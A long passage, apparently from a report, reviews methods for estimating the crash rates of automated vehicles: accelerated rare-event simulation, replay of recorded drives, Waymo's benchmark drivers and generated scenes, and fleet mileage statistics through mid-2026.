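The estimates were also only modestly precise, with an interval of plus or minus 20% at 80% confidence. Getting the same interval at 95% confidence would take about 2.3 times as many runs in both kinds of test. Under the usual formula, the figures imply about one crash in 150,000 closing cut-ins.

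That rate depends on the curves that describe human driving. For the inverse of the time to collision, an exponential curve and a Pareto curve fitted the recordings almost equally well; their scores differed by 0.23%. Zhao, Lam and colleagues chose the exponential because it was simpler. But a Pareto curve gives extreme values a much higher probability, and the extreme cut-ins are the ones that cause crashes. The two curves could therefore give quite different crash rates, and the error bar does not include this uncertainty.

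Simulating a cut-in takes only one set of random draws, made when the other vehicle crosses the line. When one car follows another, the leading driver can brake or accelerate at any time, so the tester has to draw a new acceleration at every time step. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, built a car-following model from 163,332 recorded stretches of driving, each longer than 50 seconds. They shifted the leading car's acceleration at each step to make dangerous braking more common, and reported that this made testing 300 to 100,000 times faster.

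The weight of a whole run is then the product of the weights at all its steps, and this product becomes unstable when there are many steps. If each of 100 steps either multiplies or divides the weight by 1.1, the total can be anywhere from about one 14,000th to nearly 14,000. A few runs with very large weights may then determine the result. This is the main obstacle to using the method for longer drives with more traffic.

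### A whole driving system on a Californian motorway

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) took on the much larger problem of testing a complete driving system, from camera images or laser measurements to steering and braking, without needing to know how it worked inside. They simulated about two kilometres of the I-80 motorway in Emeryville, California, with the tested car and five others.

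They trained neural networks to imitate drivers in recorded traffic from that road, and used the differences between the networks to represent differences between drivers. Each run drew about 500 random quantities, compared with three in the cut-in study. Of these, 404 set how the other drivers behaved, and the rest set the vehicles' starting positions, directions and speeds. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a chosen limit, which could be as low as 0.14 seconds.

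The cross-entropy search produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. For the 0.14-second limit, O'Kelly and colleagues first used 1.3 million plain runs to estimate the probability of a dangerous run at 12.4 per million. With 100,000 runs, the standard error was 14.1 per million for plain sampling and 8.9 for importance sampling, so importance sampling needed about 2.5 times fewer runs for the same precision. At a looser limit of 0.20 seconds, where dangerous runs were about 100 times more common, importance sampling gave no gain.

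This comparison leaves out the runs used to find the proposal. The search for this version of the software took 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000. If all 600,000 runs, including the search, had gone to plain sampling, the standard error would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the accelerated estimate. The accelerated method did better on a second driving system, which used camera images. O'Kelly and colleagues could reuse the settings from the first system, so the search took only 20,000 runs, and there was still a gain after counting those runs.

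The abstract also gives a speedup of 10 to 300 times over real-world testing for each processor used. Most of that comes from running simulations faster than real time, and a computer with more processors would increase the total speedup without any change to the sampling.

The gain from sampling was small partly because O'Kelly and colleagues restricted how far the proposal distribution could shift. Large shifts in hundreds of quantities would have made the weights unstable and the other drivers unrealistic. The search shifted towards scenarios in which traffic boxed in the tested car and the vehicles behind it drove 20% faster. It also produced many sideswipes, because the software measured danger by the time to collision from the car's centre, which made contact at the side look closer than contact at the front or rear.

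### Traffic that is dangerous only at chosen moments

Oversampling hundreds of variables at once works badly, but most crashes depend on only a few of them. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, point out that about 91.5% of American traffic deaths in 2018 occurred in crashes with only one or two vehicles. Their simulated traffic therefore behaves normally almost all the time, and only one vehicle at a time makes a dangerous move.

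They first built ordinary motorway traffic from recorded driving in Michigan, limited to daylight and dry roads. Once a second, each simulated vehicle chooses among 33 actions, which are a lane change to either side or one of 31 rates of acceleration, with frequencies taken from the recordings. The test then adds dangerous moves as follows:

- For every action open to each nearby vehicle, the software multiplies its natural frequency by the estimated chance that it will lead to a crash with the tested car.
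- The vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger, provided the total is above a threshold.
- The challenger's action comes from its natural distribution with a fixed probability, and otherwise from a distribution that favours likely routes to a crash. This is defensive sampling.
- All other vehicles continue to behave naturally, so only the challenger's altered choices affect the weight of the run.

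The software changed about 1.5% of nearby vehicles' actions, or roughly six per mile. Feng and colleagues tested two simulated driving systems, one based on standard traffic models and one trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. Each test covered 400 metres. For an interval of plus or minus 30%, the first system needed 87,400 tests instead of 43.9 million, about 500 times fewer, and the second needed 23,200 instead of 141 million, about 6,000 times fewer.

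These results are more convincing than a factor based on mileage because both methods are compared by counting the same 400-metre tests. Feng and colleagues also ran the ordinary simulation to completion. The two methods gave the same crash rates, within the stated precision, for all five types of crash that occurred with the second system. The first system crashed once every 513,000 simulated miles and the second once every 1.54 million. In this traffic model, at least, the oversampling had not hidden a second major cause of crashes.

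The size of the saving is less certain. When Feng and colleagues repeated the tests with different shares of natural behaviour, the second system needed between 2,270 and 9,400 tests on average, so the saving would be a factor of between 15,000 and 62,000.

One weak point is the estimated chance of a crash. The tester usually cannot inspect the internal workings of the ADS, so the software calculates this chance using a stand-in model. If the stand-in can handle a manoeuvre that the real ADS cannot, the software rates the manoeuvre as low-risk and does not oversample it. The resulting crashes then occur at close to their natural frequency, like the shadow crashes in the example. Results from earlier versions of the same ADS can improve the stand-in, but they would not include a fault introduced by the latest update.

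Computing time also affects how useful the method is. On 500 processor cores, the ordinary simulation of the second system took about 65 hours and the accelerated one took seconds. A 65-hour simulation would hardly delay a car's release, so acceleration matters far more when each run takes more time or money, such as when a simulator has to produce camera images or the test uses a real car.

### A real car among virtual ones

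Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, replaced the calculated rule for dangerous moves with a neural network trained to choose them. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this task because crashes are so rare that almost none of the training data is informative about them. Dense reinforcement learning removes the moments when no crash is near and joins the rest together. In one experiment, this discarded 99.3% of time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while a network trained on all the data made no progress.

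For rate estimation, the network received a higher reward when the weighted results varied less. The training data had to come from a fixed policy for choosing manoeuvres. When the network learned from traffic it controlled, the crash rate rose during training, which looked like success, but the final estimate of the ADS's crash rate was too low. Feng and colleagues could see the error because they had 234 million ordinary simulated tests for comparison, which a tester using the method to avoid running those tests would not have.

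With the fixed policy, the estimates agreed with ordinary simulation. On a two-lane motorway, the method needed an average of 91,000 tests of 400 metres instead of 190 million, or about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was 940-fold for drives of 25 kilometres, about the length of an average American commute, and about 2,370-fold in a model of a busy German roundabout. Longer drives and more complicated roads reduced the gain much less than the earlier results might have suggested.

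Feng and colleagues got their most striking results with a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source ADS, on two test tracks in Michigan. A computer added virtual vehicles to what the car perceived, so the car could respond to a dangerous cut-in without risking a real collision. The estimates reached an interval of plus or minus 30% after 156 tests on a motorway track and 117 on an urban one, whereas ordinary testing would have needed 25 million and 21 million tests respectively. In the university's account of the work, Michigan Engineering (2023) emphasises that testing becomes much cheaper when cars meet rare events in less time.

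Nobody could drive 25 million ordinary tests, so that number has to be calculated. It depends on the estimated crash rate, and a lower estimate would make the acceleration look greater. The agreement in simulation is a good reason to trust the method, but there was no ordinary result on the track to confirm the rate. The sample was also small. If a separate fault caused a crash in one test in 1,000 and the virtual traffic did not make it more common, 156 tests would have about an 86% chance of missing it.

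| Study and event | Plain sampling | Accelerated test | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Lam and colleagues, conflicts in cut-ins | 5,900 runs | 364 runs | 16 times |
| The same study, crashes in cut-ins | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 times |
| O'Kelly and colleagues, time to collision below 0.14 seconds | about 250,000 runs | 100,000 runs, plus the search | 2.5 times, before the search |
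| Feng and colleagues (2021), crashes of the second system | 141 million tests | 23,200 tests | 6,000 times |
| Feng and colleagues (2023), simulated two-lane motorway | 190 million tests | 91,000 tests | 2,100 times |
| The same study, real car on the motorway track | 25 million tests | 156 tests | 160,000 times |

The 2023 study varied the traffic and the shape of the road, two of the six layers that PEGASUS used. Feng and colleagues suggest that testers could add weather and other conditions once they have enough data on them. Until then, the estimated crash rate covers only conflicts with other vehicles and leaves out failures such as a car not recognising an object in low sun. A separate question is whether the virtual traffic behaves like real traffic.

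### Putting a bound on what the test missed

The two-cause example shows the need for protection against an estimate that is confident but too low. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) warns that importance sampling of black-box systems can badly underestimate the danger without any diagnostic sign. It extends a framework from *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) that aims for an upper bound on the crash probability instead of a single best estimate.

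The 2020 method starts with runs from any existing search, such as the cross-entropy method. A neural network learns from these runs which encounters are dangerous, and the tester uses the learned region to design the proposal. The bound is close to the true probability if the network describes the region well, and higher than necessary but still correct if it doesn't. A poor network can therefore waste the tester's time without leading them to declare an unsafe car safe.

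The example with one cause allows a simple version of such a bound. Suppose the tester knows that a more severe encounter is never safer than a milder one. A safe run at X = 13 then shows that all values below 13 are safe too. The tester treats everything above 13 as a crash, which gives an upper bound of 2.3 per million. The true rate is one per million, so the bound is valid but too pessimistic. A safe run at 13.7 would lower the bound to 1.1 per million.

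The shadow crashes would invalidate this bound, because a safe run at X = 13 gives no information about the effect of shadows. The tester could add shadows as another variable and extend the argument to them, but only after someone had thought of them. A certificate of this kind can therefore protect against a poor search among the listed variables, which is a serious danger, but not against a cause outside the traffic model.

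### Finding failures without estimating their rate

Some methods search for crashes without estimating how often they would occur. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls the other vehicles or the sensor errors. It receives a reward for making the simulated ADS fail and a penalty for unlikely events, so it tends to find plausible failures before bizarre ones. This helps engineers, who can repair a fault after seeing it once.

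But the most likely route to a crash is only one of many, so its probability is not the crash rate. In the example with one cause, a stress test would quickly find a crash at X = 13.8. To calculate the rate, the tester would also have to include every more severe crash, weighted by frequency. O'Kelly and colleagues object that searching for any crash at all ignores how likely each crash is, which they consider essential for deciding which failures to repair first. Adaptive stress testing partly accounts for likelihood by steering the search toward likely events, but it still does not give the overall crash rate.

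The two aims can use many of the same methods. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, also let an adversary control the environment, but used it both to find failures and to estimate their probability. They first tried this in a small grid world, where a simulated agent had to reach a square without entering moving lava. The agent failed in about four of every 1,000 attempts. Their method needed 552 attempts to estimate this rate, while plain sampling needed about 19,300. That is 35 times fewer attempts, but only 9 times fewer time steps, because each accelerated attempt lasted longer.

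Several papers from 2026 describe ways to generate dangerous scenes for end-to-end planners, which use neural networks to turn camera images into a planned path. According to *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), critical interactions make up less than 0.03% of real driving time, so these planners see few of them in training. On Challenger, a set of videos with aggressive cut-ins and similar moves, leading planners' collision rates were up to 26 times higher than on a standard test of ordinary recorded driving.

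In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous and Caesar (2026) turned ordinary recordings into realistic near-collisions and used them to train two planners. The collision rate of one, SparseDrive, fell from 52.7% to 28.2% on NeuroNCAP, a separate benchmark in which the planner's actions change what happens next. The other, UniAD, improved only slightly on NeuroNCAP, even though it had become much better at predicting the correct path in recorded scenes.

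The 52.7% and 28.2% figures are shares of scenes that someone chose for their difficulty. There are no weights to convert them into crashes per mile, so they are not crash rates in the sense of accelerated evaluation. The shares also seem to depend on the details of the test. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes* gives a collision rate of 28.0% for SparseDrive on NeuroNCAP, close to the 28.2% that Theocharous and Caesar reached only after extra training. The same paper reports that each planner improved most on scenes generated against itself, which suggests that a fixed set of dangerous scenes may suit one ADS better than another.

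*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) comes closer to giving a crash rate, because the mix of crash types in its generated scenes follows real crash records. Planners differed more in these scenes than on ordinary driving data. To calculate crashes per mile, a tester would still need to know how often normal driving leads into each kind of scene. The mix also comes from crashes in human traffic, and an ADS that reacts quickly but brakes for shadows would have a different mix of crashes.

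## The case for replaying recorded drives

An engineer who does not suspect that shadows make the car brake will not write a test with shadows in it, but a fleet that has driven for a year has recorded thousands of shadows, often with real traffic close behind. Developers with large archives therefore run each new version of their software through recorded drives, a practice they call resimulation. If the new version brakes hard for shadows, it will probably do so in the replay, even if nobody was looking for that fault.

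Recordings also contain details that no scenario author would include. In a recording of the transporter with the backward-facing car, the camera images show the car's headlamps, and the software has to interpret them.

The largest published body of work on resimulation comes from Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began as a Google project. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company prepared to expand from the suburb of Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix. In the recordings, crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler. People on scooters and skateboards passed close to the car at speed 17 times as often in the two new areas as in Chandler. The engineers then added scenes such as a scooter rider who starts along a crosswalk and suddenly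 veers out of it.

Replay also helps when a software update means that a developer's accumulated miles were driven by an older version. By February 2026 Waymo had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. If it had kept recordings of them all, 10,000 computers replaying the drives in real time at 25 mph could test a new version on every mile in about a month. Because whole drives contain easy and difficult moments in their natural proportions, the tester does not have to estimate beforehand how often each situation occurs. Kusano and colleagues report that large replays of this kind have revealed unknown failures, as well as situations that an earlier version handled correctly and a new one did not.

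Replayed miles are still weaker evidence than new ones. Engineers use the difficult moments in an archive to improve the software, so a later version is tested partly on situations it was tuned to handle. The recorded encounters also depend on how the old version drove. If the new version leaves larger gaps and other cars cut in more often as a result, the archive will not contain those extra cut-ins.

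### From a recording to a test

A replay has five steps:

1. The car records what its cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) detect, and software converts this into a track for every other road user.
2. Engineers rebuild the scene in a simulator from the tracks and a detailed map.
3. They place a simulated car at a chosen moment in the drive, with the recorded position and speed, and give the new software control of it.
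4. The simulator runs forward, feeding sensor data to the software and moving the car as the software directs.
5. A program checks whether the simulated car touches anyone and estimates the likely injuries from the speed and angle of impact.

A simulator needs to account for the time a real car's software takes to recognise an object and plan a response. If simulated time stops until each calculation finishes, the software will react unrealistically fast. Waymo therefore gives each part of the software a simulated delay at least as long as that part's delay on the road in 95% of cases.

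The same replay can give slightly different results each time, because messages between parts of the software may arrive in a different order. When Waymo ran one large set of tests about ten times with identical software, the scores for groups of scenarios usually changed by less than 1.5% for collisions and 0.6% for serious injuries.

### The follower who drives through

The hardest part of replaying a recorded drive is deciding what other road users do once the new software drives differently from the recording. In log replay, they repeat their recorded movements whatever the simulated car does, while in closed-loop resimulation the new software's actions change what happens next and other road users can react.

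Suppose the recorded car was travelling at 54 km/h with another car 20 metres behind it. The new software detects a pedestrian beside a crosswalk and brakes at 3 m/s², four seconds earlier than the recorded car did. In log replay, the follower continues at 54 km/h because nothing ahead of it had slowed down by then in the real drive. After 3.7 seconds it reaches the simulated car, travelling 39 km/h faster, and drives through it. The test records a serious collision because the new software braked more cautiously than the old.

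If the following car reacts after one second and brakes just as hard, it stops 5 metres behind the simulated car. If it reacts after one and a half seconds, it hits the simulated car at about 14 km/h. Closed-loop resimulation has removed an absurd result, but the assessment of the ADS now depends on a half-second difference in the follower's modelled reaction time.

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), which introduced a benchmark for simulated traffic, warns that replayed drivers seem far more aggressive than real ones because nothing can make them change course. Log replay can also make a test too easy, because a driver who braked to let the old version merge will brake again in the replay, even if the new version pushes in from further back.

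Waymo has combined the two methods. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator that first lets other road users follow their recorded paths. If one of those paths overlaps with the simulated car, a model of human collision avoidance makes that road user brake or swerve after a delay. Waymo has separate models for heavy trucks, pedestrians and cyclists, and fits them to recordings of crashes and near-crashes. Braking or swerving is a reasonable assumption for the few seconds after a change, when people have little time to do anything else. However, the model takes over only when there is an overlap, so the simulator will miss a collision that the other driver's recorded reaction happened to prevent.

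### Scoring simulated drivers

In longer replays, other road users must keep moving plausibly after their first reaction. Waymo's public benchmark, described in *Sim Agents*, compares models of these road users, known as sim agents. Each model receives a map and one second of tracks, and must produce 32 versions of what everyone does next. Each version lasts eight seconds and includes up to 128 road users.

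The score depends on how likely the recorded behaviour is, judging by the 32 simulated versions. According to *ECoSim* (2026), which presents one such model, the benchmark sorts the simulated values for each feature of the traffic, such as a car's speed, into a histogram and looks up the recorded value. If 8 of the 32 simulated speeds fall in the same bin as the recorded speed, the estimated probability is one in four. A model that produces the same average behaviour 32 times therefore scores badly whenever a real driver does something else.

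The original benchmark has nine features. Some describe movement, such as speed and acceleration. Others describe interaction, such as collisions and time to collision. The rest describe position on the map, such as whether a car leaves the road. A weighted average gives a single realism score between 0 and 1. The 2025 version added traffic-light violations and changed how it measures time to collision, so scores from different years are not directly comparable.

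The best learned models score higher than hand-written traffic rules. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) gives SUMO, a widely used rule-based simulator, 0.653 on the 2024 version of the benchmark. Newer models score almost the same. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports 0.7865 for its own model and 0.7857 for a rival called RLFTSim, while *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists SMART-R1 at 0.7855. These differences are too small to help a developer much in choosing between the newer models.

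A high score also does not mean that simulated drivers avoid crashes as well as people do. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained on 52 days of human driving had the best realism score, 0.755. Yet it collided more often than a model that scored 0.725 and learned mainly by driving against copies of itself. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) describes the benchmark as mainly a measure of similarity to the recordings, and adds a separate test that counts collisions and traffic violations among all moving road users.

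On nuPlan, another collection of recorded driving, *AutoWorld* reports a collision rate of 8.14% for its model, compared with 23.91% for the next best. That is a large improvement, but human drivers report fewer than two crashes per million miles. When simulated drivers crash this often by themselves, a tester using resimulation has to work out which collisions are evidence about the ADS.

Testers may also want to control the other drivers. In the braking example, it would be useful to rerun the test with a slightly less attentive follower. The model in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* allows such adjustments, but it scores 0.7145, and most models at the top of the leaderboard don't allow them.

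The recording shows only what happened when the car braked late, so no realism score can show how the follower would have reacted to earlier braking. Testers have to estimate that reaction from how other drivers behaved in similar situations.

### After the safety driver takes over

When a safety driver takes control to avoid a crash, the road record doesn't show whether the ADS would have caused one. Resimulation can help recover that evidence. Schwall and colleagues reran these moments in simulation as if the safety driver had done nothing.

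A study of Waymo's cars around Phoenix covered 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers in 2019 and 65,000 miles driven without them up to September 2020. The simulations used the software that was in the car at the time. According to the study, running a later version would have been misleading because the engineers had already learned from the same events. The simulations showed no contact in more than 99.9% of cases in which a safety driver took over.

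They counted every contact, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car, and found 18 actual and 29 simulated ones.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| With a pedestrian or cyclist | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **18** | **29** |

Most of the actual contacts were cars running into the back of a Waymo, which a safety driver can do little to prevent. The simulated contacts happened mainly at junctions and during lane changes, where the safety drivers had stepped in. In four of them, the Waymo was slowing to turn right when another car tried to pass it on the right, and in simulation the Waymo turned into that car's path. The actual contacts alone would have suggested that Waymo's main problem was being hit from behind.

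None of the 47 contacts was severe enough to make life-threatening injuries likely. Eight, five of them simulated, were severe enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles. Schwall and colleagues point out that nearly all the contacts involved a mistake or traffic violation by someone else. That helps assign blame, but a passenger would also want to know how often crashes occur.

The simulated results depend on assumptions about how other people would behave. In the head-on case, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. The simulated Waymo braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 mph because the analysts assumed the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. In other cases, they used one fixed reaction for each situation, although real drivers vary. Schwall and colleagues accept that later models of human behaviour may produce different results.

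### A decade of fatal crashes in Chandler

Six million miles are far too few to learn much about deaths from. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) therefore studied past fatal crashes in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*. They identified all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017 and tested Waymo's automated driving system in simulation in place of the human drivers.

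These crashes had no sensor recordings, so an outside engineering firm reconstructed them from police reports, photographs and other evidence. The firm did not know the work was for Waymo or how it would be used. After removing crashes with missing records or unsuitable roads, and vehicles unlike Waymo's, Scanlon and colleagues had 72 crashes left, with 91 drivers to replace. In 52 cases, the ADS replaced the driver who made the first unexpected move, whom they call the initiator, and in the other 39 it replaced the driver who had to respond.

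Scanlon and colleagues adjusted the timing so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. Putting the ADS at the original driver's starting point would have made the test too easy, because if that driver was speeding, a car at the legal limit would arrive later and might miss the other vehicle by luck. They started the ADS too far away to detect the other vehicle, which continued without braking or swerving. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

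In the initiator's role, the ADS avoided all 52 crashes. In the responder's role, it avoided 32 of 39 and made four less severe. In one of those four, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7%. In the other three, another vehicle hit it from behind. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) emphasises that the ADS did well in all 20 simulations with a pedestrian or cyclist.

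The perfect result for initiators is less impressive than it looks, because many of the original drivers had run a red light, drifted out of their lane or turned across traffic without enough room. The ADS avoided these crashes by following the rules its designers had given it, in a simulator where its sensors worked normally. The test would therefore not reveal a fault such as misreading a traffic light in low sun. It also cannot include crashes that a human driver would never have caused, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge.

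The responder results are more informative because the ADS had to deal with somebody else's mistake. It avoided 32 crashes as the responder, 20 of them without hard braking or steering, for example by slowing down early. But the reconstructions left out most of the other traffic, since police reports rarely describe it. A van that blocked the original driver's view may therefore have been absent when the ADS faced the same crash.

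Every human driver in the sample was in a fatal crash, and some were drunk. Almost any sober, attentive driver would do better on these crashes, so the results are weak evidence of how the ADS compares with good human driving.

### An attentive driver as the benchmark

Waymo addressed this with a model of a driver who is never drunk or distracted, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"). Its reaction time depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent, so it reacts sooner to a car that suddenly swerves than to one that slowly drifts. It then brakes, swerves left or swerves right, whichever gives the best result.

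Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, ran this model through 16 of the Chandler cases in which Waymo's ADS had needed to brake or steer hard. The ADS prevented 12 of the crashes and reduced the total risk of serious injury by 93%, while the model driver prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. A difference of two crashes is small, although the ADS had the lower injury risk in all 16 cases. Perhaps more important, an attentive person would have prevented most of these crashes too.

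Waymo then used the model driver as the pass mark in a much larger programme. Before it began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, the company ran its software through more than 13,000 scenarios in which another road user does something dangerous. Kusano and colleagues explain that engineers built most of them from sensor data collected on a test track, where staff acted out the situation at a safe distance. In the simulator, the engineers could then move the other vehicle closer or speed it up. They used fully artificial sensor data for scenes too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those with trams.

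Kusano and colleagues sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. The automated driving system (ADS) had to do at least as well as the model driver in every group, on both collisions and serious injuries, so good results with cars could not make up for bad ones with cyclists. Waymo gave the model driver a faster reaction time in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which made those groups harder to pass. Kusano and colleagues report that the ADS passed, but do not give the number of collisions in each group.

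Waymo acknowledges that the programme cannot produce a crash rate, because its scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur. The programme also concentrates on cases that separate good reactions from bad ones, so it includes few in which the model driver would easily avoid a crash. A car that brakes for shadows could therefore pass. Waymo relies on replays of ordinary driving and other methods to find such faults.

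Waymo's engineers checked the library's completeness by reviewing 419 simulated collisions from test drives in which a safety driver had taken over and another road user had started the conflict. The library did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of these, a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in a way the library did not include. The sample consisted of difficult moments, so the figure does not mean that the library missed a quarter of all traffic. Still, it had these gaps even though Waymo had more than ten years of road testing and had checked its list against national crash databases. Finding the gaps in recorded drives supports the case for replay, but also suggests that more remained.

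Waymo's own staff carried out all these studies. They chose the software, built the simulator, set the reaction time of the model driver and decided what counted as a pass. Such decisions involve a lot of judgement. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, for example, a new software version had more simulated collisions than the previous one because it braked hard where the old version had passed close by. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it, since the version still met the pass mark. That may well have been right, but outsiders cannot rerun the scenarios to check. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation nor driving is enough by itself to decide whether a car is ready.

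In June 2026 Waymo (2026) announced the Reference Driver (ReD), a successor to NIEON developed with Delft University of Technology and described in *Nature Communications*. ReD uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep events close to what they expect. The model predicts what other road users will do, updates its predictions as the situation develops, and chooses when to brake or swerve.

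The main advance is that ReD can act before an emergency begins, whereas NIEON starts each conflict at the speed the ADS had chosen. If the ADS drives too fast past a row of parked vans and hits a child who runs out, NIEON may hit the child too, and the ADS passes the test. A model that slows down beside the vans would expose the mistake. The ADS avoided most of the responder crashes in Chandler without any emergency manoeuvre, so a benchmark that ignores driving before an emergency misses much of how the ADS prevents crashes.

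Waymo also says that ReD needs no hand-written rules or human labelling, so it could assess thousands of scenarios automatically. Waymo's announcement does not report how its cars perform against ReD, but the company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can check whether the imaginary driver is as careful and competent as Waymo claims.

### Scenes that no camera recorded

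When the new software leaves the recorded path, the simulation needs new camera images as well as reactive drivers. If the software moves one lane to the left, for example, its cameras should see the street from there, but the recording contains no such images. Neural reconstruction produces them by fitting a three-dimensional model of the scene to the recorded images and then drawing it from the new position. One common technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a very large number of small, soft-edged patches of colour.

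This works well near the original route. Further away, the car should see things that were hidden from the recording cameras, such as the far side of a parked lorry, and the simulated images begin to degrade. The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, is meant to generate what the cameras missed. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that produces interactive three-dimensional scenes and was trained on a very large collection of videos. The adapted version generates lidar data as well as camera images, so it can supply both to Waymo's software.

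Engineers can use the model to extend a recorded drive. In one of Waymo's examples, the simulation follows a real encounter with a car going the wrong way, then switches to generated images as the ADS takes evasive action. Engineers can also change the weather, rearrange the road, add other vehicles or describe a new scene in words. Waymo's simulated scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, none of which a developer could easily record in quantity.

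The announcement supports its claims of realism with videos, but does not report how closely the generated data match real sensor readings or whether the ADS reacts to a generated scene as it would to the real one. The second question matters more for testing, because an image can look convincing to a person and still contain small errors that change what the software detects. A generated lidar reading of an elephant is also hard to check if the fleet has never encountered one.

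Other recent work stays closer to recorded behaviour. *AutoWorld* also uses a world model, but it generates the movements of road users. *ECoSim* lets a tester direct a simulated driver by sketching its path or giving an instruction in words. It can also create unusual events by transferring a recorded driver's behaviour to another driver in a similar situation, so that an aggressive merge from one junction appears at another. This method produces more plausible manoeuvres than inventing them, but limits the tester to things that somebody has done.

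With generated scenes, engineers can test many more of the situations they can imagine, but the model doesn't tell them how often those situations occur.Osampling scenes from it at random wouldn't either, because the results would partly reflect the videos in its training data, and people are more likely to film a tornado than an ordinary drive to work.

Waymo's model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with camera and lidar data. This may be its most useful feature for finding surprises, because the company can use real events from roads where its cars have never driven. The transporter with the backward-facing car could be added to the tests this way, even if no engineer had thought of it. But dashcam clips, like accident reports, can't be used to work out how often such events happen per mile.

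## The case for counting real miles

A fleet's driving has a known mileage, unlike a dashcam clip, so its operator can calculate crash rates. If a fleet drives 100 million miles and other drivers hit its cars 50 times after those cars brake for shadows, the rate of such crashes is one per 2 million miles. Engineers can measure this without listing shadows as a hazard beforehand, modeling the following driver or estimating how often the sun is low. Public roads also produce situations that no engineer has thought of.

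In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles drove around it. A fifth hit a pickup truck in the next lane, and the pickup crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. A catalogue of city-street scenarios would probably not have included this crash, because the car was not supposed to be on a freeway.

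### 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the 275 million that RAND calculated a test on deaths would require if none occurred. The total at the end of 2025 was 170.7 million, so the fleet drove about 100 million miles in six months.

Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

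| Outcome, through June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

The mileage is large enough that chance could not plausibly explain the difference in injury and airbag crashes. For serious-injury crashes, of which there were three, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%, if the human figure is right. Single cities give much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious injuries for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance there. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

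The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers fewer miles, 56.7 million, and sorts crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's newer figures show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of this type where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes, from 169 to 88. A Waymo can avoid turning across traffic, but it can do less about an inattentive driver behind it. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

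### The IIHS comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal. The paper uses the crash reports that federal rules require from operators of automated cars. These include scrapes that a human driver would never report, so comparing them directly with police records would be unfair to the automated cars.

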